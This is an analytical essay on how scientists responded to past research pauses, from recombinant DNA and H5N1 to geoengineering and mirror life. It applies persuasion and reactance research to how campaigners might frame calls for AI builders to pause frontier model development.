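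The people at the two meetings were probably not all the same, and the evidence had also changed. By early 1978 Berg could point to more than 250 studies of recombinant DNA with no sign of harm. Kennedy dropped his bill after scientists opposed it, and NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of the year. If scientists had resisted the bills only because Congress threatened their freedom, new evidence of safety should have made little difference to them. We can't test whether it did, because the evidence improved while the threat was greatest.

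### Virologists who paused, then objected to a pause

In gain-of-function research, scientists make a microbe more virulent, more transmissible, or able to infect new species. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets. That December the American government asked two journals to leave out details that could help someone copy the work, as Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) describes.

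A month later Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), the pause covered research likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and experiments on the viruses that already spread between ferrets. Other work on H5N1 could continue.

The pause was less spontaneous than it looked. Paul Keim, who chaired the government's biosecurity advisory board, had promoted it with Fouchier and Kawaoka, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. The researchers also had a good reason to stop before somebody forced them to, so their agreement doesn't show how scientists respond when they are completely free to refuse.

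The 39 signatories did not accept that their work was unsafe either. The Independent reported that they called their laboratories safe and secure, but acknowledged public concern and said governments needed time to discuss it. They agreed to stop so that other people could decide what to do, rather than to control, in Witte's terms, a danger that frightened them. This suggests that researchers can support a pause even when they reject the warning behind it.

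The pause on H5N1 transmission research was planned for 60 days but lasted about a year. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) made their case in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* on 9 October, 263 days into the pause. By then, some governments had reviewed their safety rules and others had decided not to. The letter that ended the pause in January 2013, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, argued that the benefits outweighed the risks because a transmissible virus could also emerge in nature.

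A new dispute began in 2014 after accidents involving anthrax, smallpox and bird flu in American government laboratories. The Cambridge Working Group (2014), made up of scientists and other experts, argued that making new strains of dangerous viruses that spread easily posed a much greater risk than ordinary laboratory accidents. It wanted researchers to curtail these experiments until there was a quantitative, objective and credible assessment of their risks and benefits compared with safer approaches, according to Relias Media's *Lab incidents divide scientists on research on potential pandemic agents*.

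The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, one of the group's leaders, had already argued for alternatives that would let virologists keep studying influenza without making these strains. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) wrote that research that puts human lives at risk needs to offer humanitarian benefits that safer methods can't provide.

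Fouchier, Kawaoka and others formed a rival group called Scientists for Science, which expressed confidence that researchers could study dangerous pathogens safely. One of the founders wrote in Boston University's *POV* that the group considered it "not rational" to ban certain types of experiment. This is more an argument about the merits of a ban than an appeal to freedom.

Scientists for Science also argued that risks and benefits are hard to assess accurately, because the results of research are often unexpected and accumulate over time. If they were right, the Cambridge Working Group's condition for resuming the experiments might never be met to everyone's satisfaction. The group asked for a temporary limit, but it could easily have looked permanent to Fouchier, especially after a 60-day pause had lasted a year.

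The two groups were less opposed than their statements suggest. Lipkin (2014) explains in *Talking Points* that he signed both statements because he saw merit in each and thought neither was ideal. NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022) includes the views of two other scientists who had signed the Cambridge Working Group's statement because they supported discussion, but had never supported a moratorium. One of them had also signed the rival statement. Like the interviews with people who signed the 2023 AI letter, these cases suggest that signatures don't reliably show what the signers want to stop.

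On 17 October 2014 the US government announced a review of gain-of-function research and paused new funding for such work on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, according to the minutes of its biosecurity board (NSABB, 2014). The pause lasted until 2017. Scientists who depended on federal grants had little choice but to comply, so their compliance is almost no evidence of whether they accepted the reasons for the pause.

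Scientific American's *A Call for Urgent Talks on Mutant Flu-Strain Research* reports that the European Society for Virology had already complained to the European Commission after the Dutch government pushed Fouchier to apply for an export licence to publish his results. The society called this an inappropriate way to regulate sensitive research, but asked the Commission to consider other kinds of oversight.

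### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. On 17 January 2022, more than 60 climate scientists and governance scholars asked governments for an international agreement not to use it. They argued that no system could govern it fairly globally, according to the Institute of Development Studies' *Scientists call for International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering* (2022).

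In their open letter *We Call for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*, the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaigners asked governments to control and restrict the technology's development, as well as promise not to deploy it. The commitments they proposed included ending public funding for development, banning outdoor experiments and refusing patents, with no date for lifting any of these limits.

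A ban on outdoor experiments would leave computer modelling legal, although researchers could lose public money if a funding agency decided their models helped to develop the technology. However, the University of Sydney's *Experts call for an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering* (2022), a news item about a signatory who worked there, described the proposal as a call to ban research. As with the word missing from *Nature* in 1974, a researcher could have reacted to a broader restriction than the one proposed.

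Thirteen months later, more than 60 scientists published a letter asking for much more research. They included James Hansen, who had warned Congress about global warming in 1988. Hiar (2023) reports in *Efforts to Block Sunlight Get Boost from Prominent Scientists* that they supported field experiments, which the campaigners wanted to ban. The number of signatures later rose above 110. In March 2023, another group made a similar case. *Solar Radiation Modification is risky, but so is rejecting it* (Wieners, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2023) called for balanced research into the benefits as well as the dangers.

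Asking for more of what someone else wants to forbid could be an attempt to restore a threatened freedom. But the scientists also worried that the world would not cut emissions fast enough, which would have given them a reason to write even without a proposed agreement. Many were climate scientists whose own work the agreement might not have restricted.

The exchange was fairly polite. In their reply, the campaigners welcomed the fact that the researchers weren't calling for deployment, and pointed out that 62% of them were from the United States (Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, 2023). In another open letter for research, published in SRM360's *Scientists call for more climate intervention research*, the signatories said they trusted that colleagues shared their concern for the planet. They wanted "research now to inform deployment, if ever". They defended research mainly because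 it would help society make a better decision, whereas Berg had defended inquiry itself.

Neither side has persuaded the other to give up. The campaign had over 410 academic supporters when it replied in 2023 and now has more than 640, according to its website. It addressed its request to governments rather than individual scientists, so continuing the research was not defiance in the way that ignoring the 1974 moratorium would have been.

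### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, but life uses only one form of each. Proteins consist almost entirely of "left-handed" amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Thirty-eight scientists warned in the journal *Science* in December 2024 that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and spread because few natural enemies could attack it.

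The scientists thought it would take at least a decade to make a mirror organism. They recommended that nobody try, and that funders refuse to pay for the attempt, unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Chemists could continue to make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

Some of the scientists who asked colleagues not to create mirror life had once wanted to create it. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had worked towards a mirror cell and gave it up after studying the danger. Like Berg, she could ask colleagues to stop work she had already stopped herself. She also had less to lose than someone would with a working mirror bacterium or a company that depended on one.

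At meetings in 2025, the harder question was which research to restrict. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, could help chemists make mirror drugs in large quantities, but it would also be a step towards a mirror bacterium. A limit on mirror ribosomes would hinder chemists who want them for research much more than a ban on an organism nobody knows how to make. The original warning seems to have met no organised opposition like Scientists for Science, but such opposition might still emerge if funders or governments extended the limit to tools like the mirror ribosome.

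### The cases compared

| Limit | Who asked | What was to stop | How long | What remained open | How scientists responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA letter, 1974 | Eleven scientists, several of whom used the method | Two types of experiment | Until they could evaluate or contain the hazards; about seven months | Other recombinant DNA work, with care | Some protested, but apparently everyone complied |
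| Cambridge moratorium, 1976 | City council | Recombinant DNA research in the city | Three months, then three more | Research elsewhere | Publicity campaign; one laboratory moved |
| H5N1 pause, 2012 | Influenza researchers, after government pressure | Making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals | 60 days; about a year in practice | Other H5N1 research | Complied, then argued for ending it |
| Cambridge Working Group, 2014 | A mixed group of scientists and other experts | Creating potential pandemic pathogens | Until an assessment of risks and benefits | Safer methods | Formed a rival group |
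| US funding pause, 2014–2017 | Federal government | New funding for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS | Until a review; about three years | Other virus research | Grant-holders had little choice |
| Solar geoengineering agreement, 2022 | Climate scientists and governance scholars | Public funding, outdoor experiments, patents and use | No end date | Computer models, perhaps without public money | Letters calling for more research |
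| Mirror life warning, 2024 | Scientists, including some who had worked towards it | Creating mirror organisms | Until strong evidence of safety | Mirror molecules | Some gave up the goal; disagreement about related tools |

One could conclude from the table that a limit meets less resistance if it comes from within the field, is narrow and leaves researchers other work to do. The 1974 letter, the H5N1 pause and the mirror life warning had all three features, and none led to an organised counter-campaign when announced. The geoengineering agreement and the Cambridge moratorium were broader or came from outsiders, and both met organised opposition.

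The Cambridge Working Group's statement fits this idea worst. It targeted a small class of experiments, proposed a temporary limit and pointed to safer methods. Some of its signatories were microbiologists. Fouchier and Kawaoka still organised against it, although they had agreed to a similarly narrow pause two years earlier.

A stricter definition of "within the field" could rescue the idea. Berg, Fouchier and Adamala all asked for a limit on something they had done or wanted to do. Lipsitch did not make new flu strains, so his request would mostly have restricted other people. This fits Silvia's finding that people resist similar communicators less, but Fouchier may also have agreed to the first pause because he could help decide when it ended. Both explanations come after the fact, and the stricter definition was chosen to fit a difficult case, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

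Six requests remain if we exclude the funding pause, which grant-holders could hardly refuse. Three of the six met organised opposition. These are the same three that came from outside groups, but only if the Cambridge Working Group counts as one. There are 20 ways to choose three requests from six, so three chosen at random would match the outside requests 1 time in 20.

If the group counts as insiders, only two requests came from outside. Both met opposition, as did one of the four inside requests. Three of the six requests chosen at random would include both outside requests 1 time in 5, so relabelling one case makes a seemingly striking pattern unremarkable. Even the 1 in 20 figure overstates the evidence for the pattern, because the outcomes were known before anyone chose or labelled the cases, and some of the same people took part in more than one.

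The three features also tend to occur together. Researchers who propose a limit on their own field know which experiments their colleagues can most easily give up, so they're likely to ask for something narrow. They may also avoid requests they know their colleagues would refuse. Colleagues may therefore have complied because insiders asked for little, rather than because the requests came from insiders.

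People may resist a restriction more when they can avoid it, as Laurin and colleagues found, and scientists' resistance to the bills before Congress in 1977 fits that result. But the voluntary moratorium of 1974 was just as easy to avoid, and scientists observed it. They may not have experienced it as a restriction if they thought they were choosing it themselves. They may also have expected it to prevent stricter rules from outside, and so to protect more of their freedom than it took away.

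### Why AI may be different

These cases are famous partly because something dramatic happened in them. Historians would be less likely to write about a request that scientists quietly ignored or accepted without argument. We don't know how many such requests there were, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often scientists comply.

The commercial stakes were also much lower than they are in AI. When Boyer signed the 1974 letter, he was a university scientist with no recombinant DNA company to protect. He co-founded Genentech in 1976, and its shares doubled as soon as they began trading in 1980. We can't know whether he would have signed after starting the company. Frontier AI companies, by contrast, already depend on the models that a pause would restrict.

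Biologists who were asked to stop could usually do other research. Curtiss could still study many bacteria without building new plasmids (small circles of DNA that bacteria can exchange), and an influenza researcher could return to natural viruses during the 60-day pause. If Ruth's company stopped training frontier models, she could work on safety or improve existing products, but the company would have much less reason to employ her.

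The biologists' funding also made coordination easier. The NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects in the United States and could withhold money from anyone who broke its guidelines. A scientist who followed the rules could therefore be fairly confident that American rivals would do the same. No single funder has this power over the leading AI companies, so Ruth has more reason than Curtiss did to fear that only her side would stop.

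The six-month AI pause proposed in 2023 was similar in length to the 1974 moratorium, but the proposal came from outside the leading companies and covered their main work. A closer equivalent would be a letter from leading engineers at several AI companies that named a few of their own experiments to postpone, set a date to review the decision and invited their rivals to join.

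## Do requests built around choice, efficacy or solutions meet less resistance?

Requests that affirm people's freedom to refuse, or show that a remedy would work, probably meet slightly less resistance on average. The benefit varies a lot between experiments, though, and nobody seems to have measured it for a request as demanding as stopping AI development. Also, a campaigner who wants a binding halt can't honestly tell AI developers that they are free to refuse.

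### Three meanings of "solution-focused"

A campaigner told to make her message "more solution-focused" could reasonably respond in three ways. She could keep her demand for a six-month halt but word it more gently. She could keep the demand and explain why a halt would work and how readers can help bring it about. Or she could ask for something else, such as a shorter halt or money for tools that would let outsiders verify whether developers were obeying a pause.

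Gentler wording and information about efficacy change the framing of a call for a halt, but asking for something else is a different request. Suppose that 20% of engineers support a blunt demand for a halt and 60% support a polite request for verification tools. Politeness might explain some of the 40-point gap, but the engineers may simply prefer tools to halts. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 were supporting tools, so their signatures don't show how much support a better-worded call for a pause would have received.

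The effect of showing that a proposal can work can be hard to separate from the effect of changing the proposal. If inspectors can already detect large training runs, a campaigner who mentions this is only informing her readers. Adding a new inspection scheme to her proposal changes the request, so an engineer who then supports it may be responding to a better plan.

### Telling people that they are free to refuse

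The simplest technique is to add a sentence telling people they are free to refuse. Guéguen and Pascual (2000), in *Evocation of Freedom and Compliance*, had four young people ask 80 strangers in a mall for coins for the bus. Half of the strangers also heard "But you are free to accept or to refuse." Of those, 47.5% gave money, compared with 10% of the others. They also gave more on average ($1.04 per donor rather than $0.48), although the lower figure is based on only four donors.

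An obvious explanation from reactance theory is that people don't need to defend a freedom the speaker has just acknowledged. Guéguen and Pascual also suggested that the sentence might make people feel more responsible for the stranger, encourage them to see the gift as their own decision, or make them feel guilty about refusing. If guilt is the reason, the technique works by adding pressure. An engineer might support a pause out of guilt yet feel less free than before.

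Later experiments mostly found smaller effects than the bus-fare study, whose result corresponds to a correlation of about .41. Carpenter's 2013 meta-analysis covered 42 results from 22,233 people. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) analysed the same data in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* and found an average correlation of .18 (a d of about 0.36). *Free to Say No* (2017) reports two more positive results, with strangers more willing to complete a survey or lend their phone after hearing "feel free to say no".

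The most recent meta-analysis, *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023), is much less encouraging. It pooled 52 experiments and found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations. But the researchers considered only seven of the studies to have a low risk of bias, and those averaged 0.11, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.40. They also estimated that if researchers published every result, only 6% of experiments like these would find a statistically significant effect, barely more than the 5% expected if the sentence did nothing. Pascual, one of the researchers, helped to invent the technique, so rivalry is unlikely to explain these findings.

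Even if the effect is real, it may not extend to pause calls. Fillon and colleagues found that the technique worked better face to face than in other settings, but most builders read pause calls on a screen. Pascual, Guéguen and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of the 'Evoking Freedom' Technique*, pointed out that earlier studies had used requests that demanded little. They tested a more disturbing request, asking people to hold a transparent box with a live creature inside, but this is still much less demanding than giving up a training run.

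### A closing line that restores choice

A restoration postscript is a short closing passage that tells readers the decision is theirs. *Psychological Reactance and Promotional Health Messages* (Miller, Lane and colleagues, 2007) tested one in messages about exercise. According to *The Dynamics of Reactance and Cognitive Structure* (Bessarabova, 2010), readers of a forceful message felt less threat to their freedom if it ended with the postscript. Miller and colleagues did not examine whether the postscript made the message more persuasive.

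Bessarabova tested that question with messages about recycling. Each message was forceful or mild and ended with either a restoration postscript or a filler passage unrelated to freedom. The filler controlled for length, since a longer message might seem more considerate whatever it says. Without a postscript, the forceful message produced a boomerang effect compared with a group that read no message. The postscript helped more after a forceful message than after a mild one, where it may even have reduced persuasion.

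*Reactance, Restoration, and Cognitive Structure*, a published experiment with 143 participants, also found that the postscript worked for forceful messages about recycling but not for mild ones. The two studies have the same topic and a very similar design, and may share participants, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

If the pattern holds, a postscript mainly repairs a message that the writer could have worded better. "All labs must stop now" might benefit from "but the decision is yours", although the two statements fit together awkwardly. A courteous call for a pause would gain little from the same ending, and could lose support if readers took it to mean that the writer didn't think stopping was very important.

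Bessarabova also measured attitudes immediately, after one minute and after two minutes, and her results suggest that reactance may not last. An engineer who takes several months to form an opinion of a pause might forget her irritation at the request long before she has to act on that opinion.

A message that provokes more reactance can still be more persuasive. Bernard's *Examining the Use of Alternative Restoration Scripts on the Psychological Reactance Process* reports an experiment with 396 people in which forceful messages about exercise and nutrition caused more anger and negative thoughts than mild ones, but also more favourable attitudes. A campaigner who judges drafts only by how much they annoy people could therefore discard the more persuasive one.

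### Warning people that they may feel pressured

A campaigner can also warn readers that the request may annoy them. *The Following Message Might Make You Mad* (2011) proposes warning people that they may feel reactance and preparing them to resist it. A pause call might begin, "What follows asks you to give something up, and you may be tempted to reject it for that reason alone." A reader who then feels annoyed has an explanation for the feeling and may be less likely to treat it as evidence that the request is wrong.

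The warning has to be about the reader's reaction, not just the writer's intentions. Bessarabova describes a 1998 meta-analysis of 12 studies in which people who knew that a persuasive message was coming were less persuaded by it. A warning that says only "We are about to try to change your mind" would therefore probably do more harm than good.

According to *Two Sides of the Same Quip*, experiments have found that this kind of preparation can reduce reactance, but mainly when the message itself is mild. Postscripts show the reverse pattern. Neither technique is among the 30 types of message design that O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed, so we have no average effect to compare with the one for "you are free to refuse".

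AI builders might also find the warning patronising. Ruth, the hypothetical engineer, may have a good argument about enforcement. If she first reads that she will want to reject the request because she feels pressured, she could reasonably conclude that the writers have dismissed her objections before hearing them.

*The Uncertainty-Dissuasion Model of Reactance Inhibition* (Adam-Troian and Bélanger, 2024) proposes that persuaders raise doubts about the position their audience already holds instead of arguing for their own. For example, a campaigner might ask Ruth how confident she is that her company's tests would catch a dangerous model. Gates's long interviews with AI researchers worked in a somewhat similar way. But the paper offers a theoretical framework and does not test the whole method, and a question meant to unsettle someone can feel as manipulative as a command.

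### Stories and jokes

A story may provoke less reactance than an argument because readers are following the characters and don't notice the attempt to persuade them. A pause call could describe an engineer who discovers a dangerous ability in a model the night before its release, and leave readers to draw their own conclusion. In the usual experiment, one group gets a story and another gets a plain message with the same recommendation. Across 34 such comparisons, O'Keefe and Hoeken found an average correlation of .07 in favour of stories (a d of about 0.13). These experiments measured persuasion, so they don't show whether the stories reduced reactance.

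People may also find it hard to stay annoyed with someone who makes them laugh. The vaccination experiment in *Two Sides of the Same Quip* tested humor as well as forceful wording. Half of the 190 participants saw a post with a joke that anyone who had survived an arcade ball pit as a child needn't worry about what was in the vaccine. The others saw a neutral sentence about how well the vaccines worked.

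The joke succeeded as a joke, with average ratings for humour of 4.08 out of 7, compared with 2.08 for the neutral sentence. But it did nothing to reduce the sense of threat created by "You MUST get a COVID-19 vaccine". It also had two opposing effects on attitudes to vaccination:

- People who found the post funnier felt less reactance, which was worth about 0.09 points on a seven-point attitude scale.
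- People who saw the joke felt more reactance than their ratings of its humour would predict, which cost about 0.16 points.

Together these leave attitudes about 0.07 points less favourable. The researchers suspect that some readers thought a public health agency was being flippant about a deadly disease, or disrespectful to people with doubts about the vaccine.

Both estimates are uncertain, because existing distrust of the vaccine could make people both dislike the joke and resent the post. This would make humour look more soothing than it is, and would also exaggerate the harmful effect, because the model calculates harm as whatever is left after the benefit of humour. The safest conclusion is that the joke did not clearly help.

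Across 58 experiments on many subjects, humorous messages were slightly more persuasive than serious ones, with an average correlation of .12. A joke in a call to prevent human extinction would raise much the same objection as one about COVID-19. Readers might laugh and still conclude that the writers don't believe in the danger.

### Adding a feasible action

Showing people that a remedy would work does more to counter hopelessness than irritation. In Wong and Cappella's anti-smoking experiment, for example, frightening messages worked only when paired with a strong case for efficacy.

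O'Keefe and Hoeken found average correlations of .20 for messages that presented the recommended action as effective and for messages that presented it as easy. They also found a smaller advantage (.10) for specific recommendations over general ones. "Ask your manager to postpone the next training run until an outside team has tested the current model" might therefore do slightly better than "Help slow AI down".

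The averages of .20 are larger than those for stories and jokes, but they also come from studies of persuasion, so we can't infer that efficacy information makes people less angry. Ruth, for example, could resent a well-designed plan and still support it.

The information also has to be true. An anti-smoking campaign can easily meet this requirement by telling smokers about an existing helpline. But a campaigner who tells Ruth that inspectors could catch every company that cheated needs a real method of inspection, and Ruth may know more about its weaknesses than the campaigner does.

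### Small effects that vary between studies

O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants. Each study compared two versions of a message, such as a humorous and a serious one. The average correlation for each of the 30 types of comparison was typically about .10. They liken this to the difference between IQ scores of 133 and 136, and add that the true averages may be even smaller if researchers published successes more readily than failures.

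They also calculated prediction intervals, which are more useful to a campaigner than the usual confidence intervals. A confidence interval gives a plausible range for the average effect over many studies, while a prediction interval gives the range in which the effect would probably fall in the next study and so, roughly, in the next campaign. For 28 of the 30 comparisons, the prediction interval included both positive and negative values, so the version that does better on average could do worse next time.

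| What the researchers varied | Results pooled | Average r | Range for 95% of similar new studies | Rough chance of the opposite effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are free to refuse" or no such sentence | 42 | .18 | −.01 to .35 | 3% |
| Story or plain message | 34 | .07 | −.11 to .24 | 20% |
| Humorous or serious message | 58 | .12 | −.30 to .50 | 30% |
| Strong or weak claim that the action works | 24 | .20 | −.15 to .50 | 10% |
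| Strong or weak claim that readers can do it | 21 | .20 | −.14 to .50 | 10% |
| More or less evidence | 31 | .23 | .04 to .40 | 1% |

The last column is a rough estimate that assumes the effects follow a bell curve. It can't correct for biased studies, which is a serious problem for the first row. "You are free to refuse" looks fairly dependable here, but Fillon and colleagues found that only seven studies in this body of research had a low risk of bias. If researchers mostly published successes, the technique would look more consistent than it is.

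Giving more evidence is one of only two techniques in the review that would be expected to help nearly every time. The other is to confuse people briefly before presenting an offer attractively, which would be a poor fit for asking engineers to think carefully about extinction. The machine-learning researchers who rated introductions to AI risk for Gates and Burns also said they wanted empirical evidence. A campaigner with limited time to improve a pause call might therefore do better to look for another good experiment than to worry about the word "must".

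O'Keefe and Hoeken divided the studies by features such as audience, medium and topic to check whether a technique with a small average effect might be reliable under the right conditions. The effects remained small and inconsistent, even when they considered two features at once. For half of the comparisons, though, there were too few studies to examine even one feature. Software engineers may respond strongly to some technique, but nobody has collected the data to test this.

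Combining techniques may not help much either. *Does "chaining" always really work towards compliance gaining?* describes studies of charitable giving in which researchers told people that they were free to refuse, that others had donated, or both. The combination worked no better than either message alone, perhaps because the first reduces social pressure and the second increases it. "You are free to refuse, but over 1,300 of your colleagues have signed" could have the same weakness.

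O'Keefe and Hoeken think advisers can reasonably choose the version of a message that does better on average, but shouldn't promise that it will win or that the difference will be large. For a call to pause AI, this justifies removing insults and needless commands, which has no drawback and probably helps a little, but it doesn't justify telling a campaign that AI developers rejected its last letter because of the wording.

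The finding concerns differences between versions of a message, so two pause calls found equally persuasive could both work well or both fail. A small difference can sometimes matter. If a company's leaders were evenly divided over whether to join a pause, persuading one more of them could decide the result.

### One request in four versions

Suppose that a campaigner writes to Ruth, who thinks advanced AI is dangerous, enjoys her work and doubts that rival companies would stop. The campaigner could send any of these:

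- **Commanding:** "You must stop training models more capable than today's for six months. You have no alternative."
- **Choice-affirming:** "We ask you to stop training models more capable than today's for six months. You are free to accept or refuse."
- **Efficacy-focused:** "We ask you to stop training models more capable than today's for six months. Only five companies train such models, and inspectors can detect every large training run, so a joint halt would work. You can help by telling your managers that you would support one."
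- **A different request:** "We ask you to help build tools that could verify a future pause."

The factual claims about companies and inspectors are invented, but we can assume they are true and that Ruth believes them. Each theory then makes its own predictions about her response.

| Version | Reactance theory | Witte's theory of fear appeals | Solution aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanding | Most anger, and some loss of support | She sees no useful action, so she may avoid the subject or play down the danger | If she dislikes the halt, she doubts the danger more |
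| Choice-affirming | Less anger, and slightly more support | Little improvement, because she still doubts that a halt would work | As much doubt as before, because the remedy is the same |
| Efficacy-focused | Gentle wording reduces anger, but a halt that could really happen may threaten her more | Most support for the halt | As much doubt as before, unless she dislikes inspections too |
| A different request | Little anger, unless she sees the tools as a step towards a halt | She can act at once, if she thinks the tools will be used | Less doubt, if she likes technical remedies |

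The efficacy-focused version is the most informative, because a credible plan should persuade Ruth if doubt is her main obstacle, but could anger her if she is defending her freedom. The plan could do both at once, so a researcher would need to measure anger and support separately.

An experiment that Bessarabova describes suggests how differently people might respond to commanding and choice-affirming versions of a request. In 1992 Wright and colleagues asked women to choose between two men as possible dates. When nobody made a recommendation, 56% chose the first man. When the experimenter mentioned that she liked him, 86% did. When she said that she didn't see any choice but to choose him, only 14% did.

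Ruth is unlikely to change her mind as much. The women had no previous opinion of the two strangers, whereas she has thought about AI for years. They could also reject the recommendation only by choosing the other man, so even mild annoyance could have changed their answer completely. Bessarabova points out that studies with two options may find boomerang effects more easily for this reason. On a seven-point scale of support for a pause, the same annoyance might change Ruth's answer by a fraction of a point.

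If Ruth preferred the choice-affirming version to the commanding one, we wouldn't know whether the freedom to refuse had attracted her or the command had put her off. To find out, a researcher would need a fifth version that just said "We ask you to stop training models more capable than today's for six months." Comparing this plain request with the efficacy version would also show whether the efficacy information made a difference.

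The fourth version can't be used to test the effect of framing, because Ruth could sign it without accepting a halt of any length. If she did sign, the campaigner would still learn that she is willing to work on one of the conditions that a pause would need.

### Can a campaigner affirm choice and demand a binding halt?

Reynolds-Tylus describes a contradiction in health campaigns. A persuasive message has to be direct about what people should do, but being direct threatens their freedom to choose. Health campaigns can often sincerely tell people that the decision is theirs, because a person who ignores advice about flossing harms mainly himself. People who call for an AI pause usually believe that one company's refusal could endanger everybody, so they don't want to leave the decision to each company.

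Telling Ruth "You are free to refuse" might reduce her reactance, but it also works against the campaigner's argument. It reminds her that her company's rivals are free to refuse too, which might confirm her doubt that a pause would work.

Suppose that each of five companies has the same chance of agreeing to stop as the strangers had of giving money for the bus, and that they decide independently. The chance that all five agree is

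0.10⁵ = 1 in 100,000 without the extra sentence

0.475⁵ ≈ 2.4% with it

A technique that persuades more individuals isn't enough if a single refusal can prevent a pause. Getting nearly five times as many donors would be a large gain for a charity, but a pause that needs all five companies to agree would still fail about 98% of the time. That figure assumes each company decides independently. Real companies watch one another, so one company's agreement could make the others more likely to agree, or could tempt them to refuse and take its customers.

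If the halt is going to be law, the sentence is false. Ruth would find this out when the law took effect, and might feel deceived as well as restricted.

One solution is to ask Ruth for her support instead of her obedience: "Would you support a law that stopped all five companies at once? You are free to say no." This is honest, because she can refuse to support the law even though she couldn't refuse to follow it. It also addresses her doubt about rivals, since the law would bind them too. And if the law never passes, she will have lost far less by supporting it than she would have by stopping alone.

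The change removes the contradiction, but Ruth may still feel reactance. She is free to say what she thinks about the law, but her freedom to train models is still under threat. If Laurin and colleagues are right that people resist most while a restriction is uncertain, a campaign for a law could provoke her just when it needs her support. She may also think the choice is hollow, because she has to stop if the law passes, even if she says no. A sentence meant to acknowledge her freedom could then draw attention to how little her answer matters.

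Some builders may prefer a binding rule to a voluntary one. In an experiment by Sprengholz and colleagues, people who already favoured vaccine mandates tended to feel more reactance when vaccination was left to individual choice. An engineer who wants to stop but fears losing to a less careful rival could react the same way to a voluntary pause. She might be more reassured to hear that everyone would have to stop than that she is free to refuse.

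No experiment seems to have tested whether affirming choice increases support for a rule that would later remove it. The bus-fare studies don't answer this, because giving a stranger a few coins doesn't limit the giver's later choices. A researcher could ask engineers either to stop work themselves or to support a law that stops everyone, and add the sentence about freedom to half of the requests in each group. The results should show whether the sentence helps only when engineers who refuse the request would remain free to keep working.

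A binding halt could also leave people some choice about how to comply. Bessarabova describes a 1975 study in which Heilman and Garner asked people to taste vinegar. People complied least when they faced a penalty for refusing and could not choose the vinegar. When those facing the penalty could choose among four kinds, they complied as often as people who had a choice and a reward. This small choice seems to have removed most of their resistance, even though they still had to taste vinegar.

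A law could likewise stop large training runs while letting each company decide which approved inspectors to admit, or whether its engineers spend the time on safety research or on improving existing products. These choices would matter to Ruth and would not weaken the halt. They might still seem trivial to someone whose main project had just ended, and giving up a training run is much harder than tasting vinegar. Legislators would have to choose the options carefully. If each company could pick its own starting date, for example, all five would have a reason to wait for the others.

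## Should campaigners soften the demand to keep builders on side?

The answer depends mostly on who campaigners expect to stop AI development. If builders have to do it voluntarily, losing their goodwill could make a pause less likely. If governments have to do it, campaigners can annoy builders and still succeed, as long as they win over enough voters. Polls suggest that most Americans would support a temporary pause, but that most would choose strict safety rules over a pause.

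Softening here means asking for less than a halt, or campaigning for a halt less aggressively, rather than just choosing gentler words.

### The case for keeping builders on side

Builders understand the most advanced systems better than most people, and they can slow development without waiting for a law. They can postpone a training run, test a model for longer or warn outsiders about a danger. Governments would probably also need their help to write and enforce a good law.

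Richard Ngo made a version of this argument in 2023, in an online debate about pausing AI. He added a note saying he worked at OpenAI after a reader asked him to. The reader recalled becoming much more positive about advertising after joining Google, and more cynical again after leaving.

Ngo described two ways the AI safety community might develop. In the first, its members know more about cutting-edge models than anyone else, and talented young researchers join because they enjoy the work. When the public eventually demands regulation, many competent people are ready to help. In the second, the community comes to resemble the environmental movement. It reaches more people but alienates many of the best researchers, and the resulting laws are full of loopholes because campaigners care more about making a statement than about details. Ngo wrote that someone had already called a friend of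 his, a machine-learning researcher, "worse than Hitler".

He admitted that both scenarios were caricatures. He also wanted AI to develop more slowly, and he asked campaigners to protect the community's culture, not to stop campaigning. One reader replied that the scenarios were easy to reverse. The friendly experts might make progress too slowly, or speed up the race by bringing more talent into AI companies, while the campaigners built a coalition that won new laws and research money. Neither the original scenarios nor the reversed ones are evidence of what would happen.

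Later events are slightly reassuring about Ngo's second scenario. After three years of pause campaigns, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies still signed a request for tools to slow AI down, so the campaigns had not made cooperation impossible. We don't know how many more would have signed if the campaigns had been friendlier.

*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues more broadly that telling two groups they are enemies makes them more likely to act as enemies and less likely to look for an agreement that would benefit both. Its example is a public message in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of stopping AI, told Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, that the heads of AI companies would discard him "like used toilet paper" if they could. The objection applies even if Yudkowsky believed this, because he could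 have chosen not to emphasise it.

Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that hostility can be one-sided, so a warning may protect people who don't realise someone already treats them as an enemy. Another thought anger could move people to resist a danger they would otherwise tolerate. A third worried that people who choose their words to keep the peace will stop telling the truth. This reader's example was the hostility between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which makes plans that rely on their cooperation unrealistic. Altman's support for Amodei's September essay is only weak evidence against this.

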